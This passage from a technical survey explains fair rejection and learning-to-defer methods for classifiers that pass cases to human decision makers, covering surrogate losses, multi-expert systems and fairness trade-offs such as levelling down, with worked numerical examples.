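Another drawback of random abstention is that it can treat two people with identical records differently. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) rules this out by requiring its "Fair Bayesian" classifier to give the same answer to everyone whose recorded characteristics are all the same, and to abstain on all of them or none.

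If 100 people have identical records and 51 of them are positives, there is enough evidence to rule out both a yes for everyone and a no for everyone, so the classifier abstains. If only six people share a record and three are positives, there is not enough evidence to rule out both, so the classifier still decides. This method is different in kind from the others here, because neither low confidence nor the balance between groups triggers an abstention.

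In tests on COMPAS and two other standard datasets, the classifier was more accurate than a decision tree and a neural network on the subgroups where it made predictions. Those subgroups exclude the ones whose outcomes split nearly evenly, where any classifier would make many mistakes. The method answers an objection to the lottery but, unlike the lottery, does not try to equalise error rates or predictive values between groups such as black and white defendants.

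### From the cases kept to the final decisions

Canetti and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the cases the classifier decides. The final decisions cover everyone, so the groups have their original base rates again and the impossibility results apply. The process as a whole cannot equalise all four measures, whoever decides the remaining cases.

The invented example shows how much the guarantee leaves open. The table compares the cases the classifier keeps with the final decisions of two imaginary judges, one who never makes a mistake and one who follows the scores, calling everyone at 0.8 high-risk and everyone at 0.2 low-risk.

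| Measure | Cases kept, either group | Perfect judge, group A | Perfect judge, group B | Judge who follows scores, group A | Judge who follows scores, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 62% | 74% | 66% | 69% | 62% |
| Negative predictive value | 80% | 85% | 91% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 54% | 46% | 32% | 61% | 32% |
| False negative rate | 11% | 7% | 10% | 7% | 24% |

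Even with the perfect judge, all four measures differ between the groups. The classifier wrongly flags 19 people in each group, but group B has more people who will not reoffend, so those 19 are a smaller share of them. With the judge who follows the scores, the final decisions are the same as if the classifier had never abstained, so the 60 abstentions only cause delay. Yet the classifier still satisfies all four requirements on the cases it kept.

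Canetti and colleagues suggest that one could defend such a process on other grounds. For example, people might accept it as fair, whatever the statistics, if the decision maker never errs. They add that the second stage should appear fairer and better informed than the first, but the rejection rule includes no check for this. They note that developers could define the error rates differently once a classifier abstains.

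### Choosing each group's abstention rate in advance

In the COMPAS test, the abstention rates followed from the target distribution. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) lets developers set them directly. For example, a hospital could have doctors review 10% of men's cases and 15% of women's. The method then looks for the most accurate classifier that meets both these rates and statistical parity, which means that among the cases it keeps, it gives the same share of each group a positive answer.

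Like Chow's rule, the best rule rejects a band of scores, but the band's position and width vary by group. The parity requirement alone determines where the band is centred, while its width also depends on the abstention rate.

Developers can add the rule to an existing classifier using only unlabeled cases, because neither the abstention rate nor the share of positive answers depends on whether the answers are correct. Schreuder and Chzhen prove that, given enough cases, both requirements will nearly hold however bad the original classifier is. The guarantee is weaker for groups with few cases, so they advise collecting similar numbers from each group, which is much easier when nobody has to label the cases.

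They tested the method on census records, to predict who earned more than $50,000, and on 1,000 German credit applications. The groups were men and women, and both had the same abstention rate, set between 1% and 20%. On the census records, a moderately low rate let the new classifier match or exceed the original classifier's accuracy while also meeting parity. On the credit data, abstaining on 1% of cases preserved accuracy and made the answers considerably fairer, though the results varied more between runs. The comparison somewhat favors the new classifier, because it could skip some cases while the original had to answer them all.

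Statistical parity also differs from the four measures above because it does not depend on whether the answers are right. Chouldechova considers it hard to justify for predictions of reoffending, where it would require flagging equal shares of two groups even if they reoffend at different rates. It makes more sense in hiring or university admissions, where the law may require equal shares.

Schreuder and Chzhen suggest that developers could set a higher abstention rate for a disadvantaged group so that humans review more of its cases, which helps only if those humans judge the group well. They assume that whoever receives the cases will treat them accurately and fairly, and warn that users "must not" overlook this assumption in practice. If a hospital instead set the rates according to how often its doctors err with each group, it would have begun to defer, because a change of doctors would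 require new rates.

*Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) extends the approach to classifiers with more than two possible answers. Developers can combine a cap on abstentions with statistical parity or equalized odds, provided that some classifier can meet all the requirements at once. The assumption about the next stage remains, because the extension concerns only the classifier's own answers.

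### Rejecting predictions that look unfair

The methods described so far balance totals without checking whether any particular prediction is suspect. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) proposes IFAC, a classifier that looks for individual predictions that may be discriminatory and passes many of them to a human with an explanation.

IFAC checks each prediction in two steps. First, it looks for patterns in the classifier's past predictions. If the classifier predicts a low income for 90% of black people with a master's degree but for 40% of other people with the same degree, the first group is at risk. Second, IFAC compares each person in an at-risk group with the most similar people in the data. In the experiments, it took the ten most similar people from a favoured reference group, such as white men, and the ten most similar from outside that group. If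 the share with a good outcome differed by more than 30 percentage points, IFAC treated the prediction as unfair.

What happens next depends on confidence as well:

| | Confident prediction | Uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Looks fair | Keep | Pass to a human |
| Looks unfair | Pass to a human | Reverse |

The last cell is the most contentious. IFAC reverses a prediction that is both uncertain and apparently unfair without showing it to a human, on the reasoning that it was probably wrong. Developers decide what share of the permitted abstentions may go to apparently unfair predictions, and a smaller share means more reversals. In the experiments, more reversals brought the groups' rates of positive predictions closer together but reduced accuracy.

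The main tests used census income data and Wisconsin criminal records, with coverage set at 80%. On the income data, rejecting only uncertain predictions lowered the false negative rate for white men and raised it for other groups, in line with the warning from Jones and colleagues. The gap between white men and black women reached 40 percentage points, wider than without rejection. With IFAC, the largest gap between groups was 20 points. Accuracy was 78% without rejection, 83% when the classifier rejected only uncertain predictions and 80% with IFAC, so IFAC lost over half of the accuracy gain. On the Wisconsin data, IFAC was as accurate as ordinary rejection, but its effect on fairness was smaller.

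These figures again leave out the passed cases, but IFAC does at least give the reviewer a comparison with similar people. The paper describes two black women in their thirties who work in management. IFAC rejected a prediction of low income for both, and most of the similar white men had high incomes. Many of the men compared with the first woman had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might reasonably keep the prediction. The men compared with the second woman matched her on both, so a reviewer might overturn it.

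Every reviewer gets the explanation in the same form, including one who shares the bias it describes. IFAC uses no information about how reviewers decide, and the paper leaves the question of how people respond to its explanations to future user studies.

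## How does a classifier learn to defer to a fallible decision maker?

The fair rejection rules in the previous section control only the cases a classifier keeps. To improve the final decisions, developers need a training objective that also counts the decision maker's mistakes.

### The system loss

Madras and colleagues define a loss for the whole system. Let *s* be 1 if the classifier passes a case and 0 if it decides the case itself. Each case then adds this amount to the total:

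(1 − *s*) × classifier's loss + *s* × (decision maker's loss + *h*)

Here *h* is an optional hand-over cost, such as the price of a doctor's time. If *h* is 0 and the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the system loss is the number of wrong final decisions. The original paper uses log-probabilities with the signs reversed, but the structure is the same.

Training can change the classifier and which cases it defers, but not the decision maker, whom Madras and colleagues treat as a fixed black box. Developers therefore need training cases that record the features the classifier receives, the true answer and the decision maker's decision.

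Passing one case doesn't change the loss on any other, so developers can work out the best rule for one kind of case at a time. Take all the cases that look the same to the classifier. If it keeps them, the expected loss per case is its error rate on them. If it passes them, the expected loss is the decision maker's error rate on them plus *h*. The classifier should therefore pass when

decision maker's error rate + *h* < classifier's error rate

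Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that this rule minimises the system error rate when handing over carries no penalty. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove the version with a penalty for handing over. The 2023 paper studies a small model that can pass cases to a larger one, but the mathematics is the same when the cases go to a human.

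The rule allows for side information because it needs only the decision maker's error rate on such cases, not the extra facts behind that rate.

Under this rule, the classifier also keeps cases that nobody can decide well. Jitkrittum and colleagues give the example of cases whose labels are so noisy that nobody can beat chance. A rejecting classifier passes these on first because it is least sure of them, even though the next decision maker will do no better.

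Sending a case to the wrong decision maker adds the difference between the classifier's and the human's expected losses on that case. A deferring classifier therefore needs to route cases correctly when one of them is much better, but it can be imprecise when they are about equally good.

As with rejecting, developers can limit the share of cases the classifier passes to the doctor instead of setting the cost *h*. Under mild conditions, each limit corresponds to some value of *h*. The classifier then passes the cases where the doctor's advantage is largest, up to the limit.

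### When deferring reduces to rejecting

Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches have the same objective if the decision maker's loss is the same on every case. Call that loss *α*. Each passed case then adds *α* + *h*, which is a constant, and the system loss per case becomes

(1 − *s*) × classifier's loss + *s* × *c*, where *c* = *α* + *h*

This is the objective for rejecting with a penalty of *c*, so the same classifier minimises both objectives. Given correct probabilities, the best rule is Chow's, which passes a case on when the chance of error exceeds *c*.

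The theorem requires the decision maker to be constant, not perfect. A perfect doctor meets the condition with *α* = 0, and a doctor who gets a quarter of every kind of case wrong meets it with *α* = 0.25. The second doctor's loss is 0 on some cases and 1 on others, but the best rule depends only on expected loss, so a constant error rate is enough. Someone who decides by tossing a coin also qualifies, but a doctor who is right 99% of the time overall and misses half the cases of one rare disease does not, because that doctor's error rate varies between kinds of case.

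A confidence threshold works as well as the best deferral rule if the next decision maker's error rate is constant, but a constant rate isn't required. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the threshold does as well whenever ranking cases by the classifier's confidence gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the next decision maker. Suppose a doctor always makes half as many mistakes as the classifier. On cases where the classifier errs 10% of the time, the doctor prevents 5 mistakes per 100, and on cases where it errs 30% of the time, the doctor prevents 15. The doctor's error rate varies, but the best cases to pass to the doctor are still those where the classifier is least confident.

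This may explain why simple confidence thresholds often do well in practice. They are most likely to fail when the next decision maker is a specialist who is excellent on some cases but poor on others that the classifier also finds hard.

### An example with two groups

Suppose either a classifier or a human can decide each of 400 cases, half from group A and half from group B. In each group, the classifier finds 100 cases clear and errs on 10% of them, and it is unsure about the other 100 and errs on 30% of those. The human is much better with group A. The table shows the number of errors in each block of 100 cases.

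| | A, clear | A, unsure | B, clear | B, unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Human alone | 12 | 10 | 35 | 40 | 97 |
| Rejecting, *c* = 0.2 | 10 | 10 (passed) | 10 | 40 (passed) | 70 |
| Deferring, *h* = 0 | 10 | 10 (passed) | 10 | 30 | 60 |

The classifier alone makes 40 errors in each group. With *c* at 0.2, a rejecting classifier passes the unsure cases in both groups, because 30% is more than 20%. Errors fall to 20 in group A but rise to 50 in group B, because the human is worse than the classifier on the cases passed there.

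A deferring classifier passes the human only the unsure cases in group A, the one block where the human makes fewer mistakes than the classifier. Group A still has 20 errors, and group B has 40, the same as with the classifier alone. The system makes 10 fewer errors than with a rejecting classifier, and the human reviews half as many cases.

No other value of *c* would let the rejecting classifier match the deferring one. Below 0.1 it passes everything, which gives 97 errors, and from 0.3 upwards it passes nothing, which gives 80. Any value in between gives 70. Setting *c* to the human's overall error rate, 24%, therefore doesn't help, because the human errs on 10% of one block and 40% of another, and a single average doesn't capture that difference.

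The human is also less accurate than the classifier overall, yet the system is more accurate than either.

If each hand-over counts as 0.1 errors, the classifier should still pass on group A's unsure cases, because the human's 10% error rate plus the 10% penalty is less than the classifier's 30% error rate. If each hand-over counts as more than 0.2 errors, the classifier should decide every case itself.

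### Thresholds or a learned gate

Real developers don't know these error rates and have to learn the rule from past decisions. Madras and colleagues use two designs.

The simpler method adds two thresholds to the score of an existing classifier, which then passes every case that scores between them to the decision maker. Developers try many pairs of thresholds and keep the pair with the lowest system loss. Madras and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations, which was faster and more effective than following the slope of the loss, because the loss seemed to have many local minima.

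The human's record affects where these thresholds go, so the classifier does defer, but only in a limited way, because it can't treat two cases with the same score differently. In the example, clear cases have the same range of scores in both groups, and so do unsure cases. Across both groups, the human errs on 25% of the unsure cases and the classifier on 30%, so the best thresholds pass all 200 unsure cases to the human. The system then makes 70 errors, the same number as with rejecting.

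Separate thresholds for each group, which Madras and colleagues also use, would bring the total down to 60. This works only because the human's errors in the example depend on group. In one of their simulations, the human was unreliable with younger defendants, while the groups were defined by race. Score thresholds set by race can't account for errors that depend on age, so Madras and colleagues used their second design for this simulation.

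The second design is a learned gate, a separate function that takes the whole input as well as the classifier's score and outputs a probability of passing, *π*. During training, *π* replaces *s* in the system loss:

(1 − *π*) × classifier's loss + *π* × (decision maker's loss + *h*)

Because *π* can take any value from 0 to 1, the loss now changes smoothly, and an algorithm can improve the gate in small steps. In use, the gate passes a case when *π* is above 0.5. The gate can learn that the human does badly with young defendants, or with any other kind of case the features can identify.

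### Adding a gate to a finished classifier

Developers can add a gate to an existing classifier. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that if the classifier is already trained and deferring carries no penalty, learning the gate is an ordinary yes-or-no classification problem. Suppose that in 100 training cases, the classifier and the doctor are both right in 60, both wrong in 10, only the doctor is right in 20, and only the classifier is right in 10. The gate can't affect the outcome in the 70 cases where both are right or both are wrong, so developers can train it on the other 30 alone. The number of errors would range from 10 with a perfect gate to 40 with the worst possible one.

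With a hand-over cost, the 70 cases matter again, because passing them wastes the human's time. Jitkrittum and colleagues handle this by training a model to predict the difference in correctness, which is 1 if only the next decision maker is right, −1 if only the classifier is right and 0 otherwise. The classifier passes a case when the predicted difference is greater than the hand-over cost *h*, so developers can change *h* without retraining. This is useful for a hospital where the number of available doctors varies from day to day.

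Soen and colleagues derive the same kind of rule differently. They estimate which cases the classifier handles best and which the expert handles best, then pass a case to the expert if it looks more typical of the expert's set. They focus on classifiers that are already trained, since retraining a large modern model can be too expensive.

### Training the classifier to complement the human

An already trained classifier can be a poor match for the person it defers to. Suppose a classifier diagnoses a disease from one blood measurement and can use only one cut-off. Adults have the disease if their reading is above 50, and children have it if theirs is above 30. The hospital has 300 adult patients and 100 children, and 40 of the children have readings between 30 and 50. Its doctor is always right about adults but wrong about half of the children, whatever their reading.

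If developers train the classifier alone, they will probably set the cut-off at 50, which misclassifies 40 children but no adults. The best gate they could then add would pass those 40 children to the doctor, who would get 20 wrong. If they train the classifier and the gate together, they can set the cut-off at 30 and pass all the adults to the doctor. The system then makes no mistakes, although the classifier would do worse on its own than with a cut-off of 50.

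Mozannar and Sontag use a similar example, with straight lines in place of cut-offs, to argue against a popular method. The method trains a classifier and a separate model of the human's accuracy, then passes each case to the classifier or the human, whichever is more likely to be right. It finds the best rule if both models are flexible enough and have enough data. With limited models it can fail, because the classifier uses its capacity on cases the human could have handled.

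*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) gives the first theoretical analysis of what developers gain by training a classifier to complement the human. But such a classifier depends on the human. For example, if it has learned to leave adults to the doctor, it may be useless for adults when no doctor is available.

### Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss

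Training both parts together again requires a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag's solution is to treat "pass" as one more possible answer. A classifier with ten categories gets eleven outputs, which a standard function converts into positive numbers that add up to 1. Call the number for the true answer *p*(true) and the number for passing *p*(pass). The loss on a training case is

−log *p*(true) − [1 if the human was right, otherwise 0] × log *p*(pass)

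The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it falls as *p*(true) rises. The second term rewards passing, but only on cases the human got right. The classifier chooses the option with the highest score, and if that option is "pass", the case goes to the human.

To see why this produces the right rule, take all the cases that look the same to the classifier, and let *a* be the share that the human gets right. On average, each ordinary answer has a weight equal to its true probability, and passing has a weight of *a*. The loss is lowest when the outputs are proportional to these weights. The weights add up to 1 + *a*, so

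*p*(answer) = probability of that answer ÷ (1 + *a*)

*p*(pass) = *a* ÷ (1 + *a*)

The output for passing is the largest exactly when the human is more likely to be right than the classifier's best answer is. This is the same as the deferral rule with no penalty for handing over.

In the example with two groups, when the classifier is unsure, its best answer has a probability of 0.7 and the other answer has 0.3. In group A, the human is right on 90% of these cases, so the ideal outputs are 0.37 for the best answer, 0.16 for the other answer and 0.47 for deferring, and the classifier defers to the human. In group B, the human is right on 60%, so the same outputs are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the classifier decides the case itself.

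### Why consistency matters

A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it also minimises the true loss, given unlimited data and no restriction on the functions the classifier can learn. A classifier trained with a surrogate loss that lacks this property can learn the wrong rule no matter how much data it has.

Mozannar and Sontag show that a less accurate human can appear better than the classifier when they extend Madras and colleagues' approach to more than two possible answers. Their extension, the mixture-of-experts loss, uses different scales for the two: it scores the classifier by the logarithm of its probability for the true answer, but the human by a count of errors. If the classifier errs 30% of the time on an unsure case, its expected log loss is at least 0.61, while a human who errs 40% of the time has a loss of only 0.40.

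In the example with two groups, the ideal solution under this loss would pass every block to the human except group B's clear cases. The system would make 72 errors, which is worse than rejecting, even though the developers used the human's record. The mismatch can also make a system defer too little. In Mozannar and Sontag's image experiment, the network fitted its training data so closely that its own loss approached zero while the human's stayed the same, and it learned never to defer.

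However, consistency guarantees little for a classifier that can learn only simple rules. Mozannar and Sontag's loss has an optional setting, *α* (unrelated to the constant loss above), that reduces the weight given to fitting cases the human already gets right. Any value other than 1 makes the loss inconsistent. In their simulation with linear models, the best value was 0, which beat the method of separate confidence estimates by about 6 percentage points, while a value of 1 only matched it. Setting *α* to 0 helped because the limited classifier could ignore the cases it didn't need to learn.

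### Repairing the estimates of human accuracy

Developers may also want to know how likely the human is to be right, for instance to apply a hand-over cost after training. In principle, they can calculate this from Mozannar and Sontag's outputs as *p*(pass) ÷ (1 − *p*(pass)). But if a trained network's *p*(pass) is above 0.5, the formula gives a probability greater than 1. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that this happened on 39.4% of test images in a simulation.

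This doesn't contradict the consistency proof. The ideal value of *p*(pass) is never above 0.5, but real training only approximates the ideal, and a network can route cases well even when its estimates are impossible.

Verma and Nalisnick instead train a separate yes-or-no output for each category and another for whether the human is right. Each output is a valid probability, and the new loss is also consistent. In the same simulation, the human's estimated and actual accuracy differed by 3.0% on average, compared with 7.6% for the earlier method even after they capped its impossible values at 1. The drawback is that the category probabilities no longer have to add up to 1.

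### Guarantees for simple classifiers

In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) study linear classifiers and gates, which can divide cases only with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Even when some pair of linear classifier and gate makes no mistakes, earlier methods can fail to find it.

Part of the difficulty is unavoidable. An algorithm can efficiently find a linear classifier that makes no mistakes, if one exists, but once deferral is allowed, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a linear classifier and a linear gate that together do slightly better than a 50% error rate, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. The proof uses the case of a human who always answers no. The system then answers yes only if the gate keeps the case and the classifier says yes, so finding a good pair means finding two lines that together enclose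 the positive cases, which is already known to be hard.

For moderately sized datasets, Mozannar and colleagues give an exact method based on integer programming. For larger ones, they propose a new surrogate loss:

−2 log(*p*(true) + [1 if the human was right, otherwise 0] × *p*(pass))

The two outputs are now inside one logarithm. When the human is right, the classifier can reduce the loss to zero by putting all its probability on the true answer, putting it all on passing, or splitting it between the two. By contrast, Mozannar and Sontag's loss penalises a low *p*(true) even when the classifier passes the case. In the blood test example, that loss would keep pushing the cut-off towards the right value for adults, even though the doctor already handles all of them.

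If the permitted classifiers and gates include a pair that makes no mistakes, minimising the new loss is guaranteed to find such a pair. This holds for linear models and many neural networks. Training may not reach the global minimum, because the loss can have local minima, but in the paper's tests with linear models, ordinary training reached zero error on the training data when a perfect pair existed.

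Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether their loss was also consistent in the original sense. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proved that it is and found a wider family of losses with both properties. Some of these also work with general costs for consulting the human. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) then extended the guarantees to systems with several experts and, under certain assumptions, to gates added to a finished classifier.

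### Hand-over costs and several experts

A consistent loss can still be hard to train with. One known problem arises when developers include a hand-over cost, *h*, in Mozannar and Sontag's loss. In the loss's general form, each option's weight is the highest cost of any option minus its own cost. If the human is wrong on a training case, deferring has a cost of 1 + *h*, a wrong answer has a cost of 1 and the true answer has a cost of 0, so every wrong answer gets a weight of *h*. With 1,000 categories and *h* at 0.1, the wrong answers have a combined weight of 99.9, compared with 1.1 for the true answer. The loss remains consistent because the true answer still has the largest individual weight, but a network has trouble learning when that weight is such a small share of the total.

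*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier remedies for this problem and shows that a similar problem appears without any hand-over cost when the classifier can choose between several experts. The ideal output for each answer is then its probability divided by 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies. With one expert who is right 90% of the time, answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 get outputs of 0.37 and 0.16. With ten such experts, they get 0.07 and 0.03. In one image test, adding experts with new specialities made the whole system less accurate, although having more experts to choose from can never make an ideal system less accurate.

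Their solution, PiCCE, rewards only the expert with the highest output among those who were right on each training case. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that, as a side effect, PiCCE lowers the outputs of all the other experts who were right. An expert with a small early lead can therefore keep being rewarded while a rare specialist stops being considered.

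Montreuil and colleagues use a loss that trains one set of outputs to estimate the probabilities of the answers and a separate output to estimate each expert's chance of being right, so answers and experts no longer compete during training. The system compares these estimates only when it decides who should act. The ideal outputs are the true probabilities, and adding an expert doesn't shrink the other outputs.

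When the two parts share no network, this is close to the method of separate estimates that Mozannar and Sontag criticised in 2020. As in that method, the classifier doesn't specialise in the cases the human finds hard. This limitation does no harm when the classifier is flexible and has plenty of data, because the best answer to a case doesn't depend on who else might have decided it. For a small classifier or a small dataset, joint training still has an advantage. In *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026) note that joint training has repeatedly given better accuracy from the same amount of data, and they extend consistent joint training to systems whose decision makers are all trainable classifiers. A human expert remains fixed during training, so only the classifier and the gate can adapt.

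## Does deferring to reduce errors also correct for bias?

Deferring to reduce errors only partly corrects for bias. It protects a group from a human who often gets that group's cases wrong, but not from one who is accurate overall and still treats groups differently.

In the previous section's example with four blocks of 100 cases, group B had 40 errors under deferring and 50 under rejecting, because deferring sent none of the group's cases to a less accurate human.

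In another invented example, a classifier and a judge predict which of 400 defendants will reoffend. Groups A and B have 200 defendants each, and half of each group will reoffend. The classifier gives 100 defendants in each group a score of 0.7 and the other 100 a score of 0.3, and it labels those who score 0.7 high-risk. Its false positive and false negative rates are 30% in both groups.

The judge is wrong about only 20% of each group, but is lenient with group A and harsh with group B. The judge's false positive rate is 10% and false negative rate is 30% in group A, and these figures are reversed in group B. The judge is more accurate than the classifier on both groups, so the classifier should pass every case to the judge, which reduces total errors from 120 to 80. But a defendant who won't reoffend now has a 10% chance of being called high-risk in group A and a 30% chance in group B.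 The system loss doesn't reflect this gap because it counts all errors equally, regardless of the type of error or the defendant's group.

Recent methods often leave fairness out altogether. Soen and colleagues say their method has no explicit fairness constraint, and they warn that the pattern of cases it abstains on could leak demographic information, for example in a system that decides on loans.

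### Three meanings of bias

"Bias" can mean unequal error rates, as in the judge's treatment of defendants who won't reoffend. It can also mean unequal shares of favourable decisions, as when the judge calls 40% of group A and 60% of group B high-risk, although half of each group will reoffend. These two kinds of bias need not occur together. If a larger share of one group reoffends, a judge who never makes a mistake will call a larger share of that group high-risk.

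A third meaning of bias is prejudice, which concerns the judge's motives. A prejudiced judge who fears being overturned on appeal might decide exactly as an unprejudiced colleague would. Another judge might have no prejudice but make more mistakes with a group whose records are often incomplete. A deferral rule fitted to past decisions would steer cases away from the judge who makes more mistakes but not from the prejudiced one.

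Deferring can only act on what developers measure, and the "true" answers they use to count errors are themselves measurements, such as the arrests in COMPAS. If the police arrest members of group B more readily for the same conduct, a judge who is harsh on group B will look accurate, and a rule that minimises errors will send that judge more of the group's cases.

### A penalty for unequal errors

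Madras and colleagues deal with unequal error rates by adding a penalty to the system loss:

system loss + *λ* × ½ × (gap in false positive rates + gap in false negative rates)

The gaps are differences between two groups, and developers choose the weight *λ*. Training uses predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions so that the gaps change smoothly.

The penalty uses the system's final decisions, including the human's, so the classifier can offset bias in the human's decisions even though it can't remove it. It can pass fewer cases to the human overall or pass the two groups' cases at different rates. It could also reduce the penalty by making its own errors unequal in the opposite direction from the human's, which would look unfair to anyone who examined the classifier alone.

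Suppose the developers in the judge example can choose only what share of each group to pass to the judge. Passing everyone lowers the error rate from 30% to 20% but opens a gap of 20 percentage points in both the false positive and false negative rates. The penalty is 0.2 × *λ*, so passing is worthwhile only if *λ* is below 0.5. If *λ* is above 0.5, the classifier keeps every case and the system makes 40 more errors than if it passed everyone. The gaps close because group A's false positive rate and group B's false negative rate both rise from 10% to 30%, while the other two rates stay at 30%.

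The proof that deferring reduces to rejecting when the decision maker's loss is constant doesn't cover this penalty. The proof requires a loss that is a sum over individual cases, but the penalty compares group averages. Madras and colleagues therefore checked the equivalence by experiment. They trained one system to defer to a perfect decision maker and another to reject, then tested both with the same imperfect decision maker. The two systems had almost the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

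That supports the equivalence for a perfect decision maker, who adds no errors to either group. The equivalence may not hold for a decision maker with a constant error rate above zero, who adds more errors to whichever group's cases the classifier passes to them more often.

### Equality by making one group worse off

In the four-block example, deferring leaves 20 errors in group A and 40 in group B. Routing cases differently cannot bring group B below 40, because the classifier is already the better choice for all of that group's cases. The only way to equalise the groups is to stop passing group A's unsure cases to the human, which raises group A's errors to 40 without reducing group B's.

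Philosophers call this levelling down. Parfit (1991) used it in *Equality or priority* to object to the view that inequality is bad in itself. That view implies that a world where everyone is equally badly off is in one respect better than one where some people are better off, which most people find hard to accept. Parfit's alternative, the priority view, holds that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. It gives no reason to prefer 40 and 40 to 20 and 40, because nobody benefits from the change.

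Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that methods for making classifiers fair often level down by default. Developers usually look for the most accurate classifier that treats groups equally. They lose the least accuracy by changing the least certain decisions in both groups, which helps one group and harms the other. Reports then often give only the gap between groups, so readers can't tell who gained or lost.

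The objection is strongest when accuracy benefits each person without taking anything from anyone else. If the 400 cases are cancer scans, an extra missed cancer in group A doesn't help anyone in group B. The objection is weaker when people compete for something scarce. If the cases are applications for a fixed number of university places, and the human is better at recognising strong applicants from group A, strong applicants from group B may lose places as a result, so removing the advantage could help someone. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) similarly separates the levelling down that limited resources make unavoidable from the kind caused by the method of enforcing fairness.

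Mittelstadt and colleagues also consider levelling down as a temporary protest, as when Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. Developers could likewise withhold good performance from the better-served group until a company fixed its product for everyone. But a fairness constraint doesn't bring about such reforms by itself, and researchers who level down rarely offer this justification.

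The philosopher Larry Temkin gives a more fundamental reply. He rejects the idea behind the objection, that an outcome can't be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone. He also presents an argument, due to Ingmar Persson, that the priority view conflicts with this idea too, so the objection is no reason to prefer the priority view to egalitarianism. Even if Temkin is right, 40 and 40 is better than 20 and 40 in only one respect, so someone who cares about both equality and the number of mistakes can still choose 20 and 40.

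Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality between groups with a minimum standard for every group. If a hospital allowed at most 45 errors per group, deferring would pass in the four-block example and rejecting would fail, because rejecting leaves group B with 50 errors. They tested a minimum standard on census data, where a classifier predicted high incomes for a larger share of men than of women. Enforcing ordinary parity raised the women's share and lowered the men's. Enforcing a minimum raised the women's share to the men's level without lowering the men's, but it reduced accuracy more than parity did.

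Equality can still play a part. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines it with a baseline for each group, which rules out levelling down. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) uses equality measures to check for structural injustice, which doesn't require enforcing them. In the four-block example, the gap of 20 errors would be a sign that the hospital needs a better classifier for group B or a second doctor who knows that group's cases well. Either could reduce group B's errors, which rerouting the existing cases can't do.

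### The best rule under a fairness constraint

*A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) replaces the penalty with a limit. Developers set the largest gap between groups they will tolerate, and the method finds the most accurate system within that limit. The mathematics extends the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful statistical test with a capped rate of false alarms.

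Suppose the limit applies to the difference between two groups in the share of positive final decisions. For each case, the best rule compares three values and picks the option with the highest:

answer no: probability that the true answer is no

answer yes: probability that the true answer is yes − charge

pass: probability that the human is right − charge × probability that the human says yes

The penalty for each yes is *k* divided by the group's share of the population. It is positive for one group and negative for the other, where it acts as a reward. Developers adjust *k* until the gap meets the limit. When *k* is 0, this is the ordinary deferral rule.

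The classifier therefore answers yes on the cases it keeps when the score is above ½ + charge/2, so each group has its own threshold. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) gives a formula of the same form for a classifier that decides every case. The value of *k* is generally different, though, because the thresholds in a deferral system also have to make up for the human's decisions.

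The decision to pass a case to the human depends on both group-specific thresholds and how likely the human is to say yes to that case. Developers must therefore estimate this likelihood as well as the human's accuracy.

In the example with the judge, if the judge's false positive and false negative rates within each group don't depend on the score, the calculation is as follows. Among the high scorers in group A, the classifier's yes is right 70% of the time. The judge is right 76% of the time and calls 52% of them high-risk, so without a fairness limit they all go to the judge. A bonus of 0.125 for each yes raises the value of the classifier's answer to 0.7 + 0.125 = 0.825, and the value of passing to 0.76 + 0.125 × 0.52 = 0.825. Because the two options tie, the system can choose between them at random. If the classifier decides five-sixths of these cases, the system calls 60% of each group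 high-risk.

The system can also reach parity with a penalty of 0.125 on each yes in group B. With that penalty, keeping that group's low scorers and passing them to the human are equally good options. If the system keeps five-sixths of them, it calls 40% of each group high-risk.

| | Total errors | Called high-risk, A / B | False positive rate, A / B | False negative rate, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
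| Classifier decides everyone | 120 | 50% / 50% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| Judge decides everyone | 80 | 40% / 60% | 10% / 30% | 30% / 10% |
| Classifier keeps 5/6 of A's high scorers | 85 | 60% / 60% | 32.5% / 30% | 12.5% / 10% |
| Classifier keeps 5/6 of B's low scorers | 85 | 40% / 40% | 10% / 12.5% | 30% / 32.5% |

Parity adds only five errors here, far fewer than the 40 that the heavy penalty added when developers could choose only what share of each group to pass. It also nearly closes the gaps in error rates, partly because both groups reoffend equally often.

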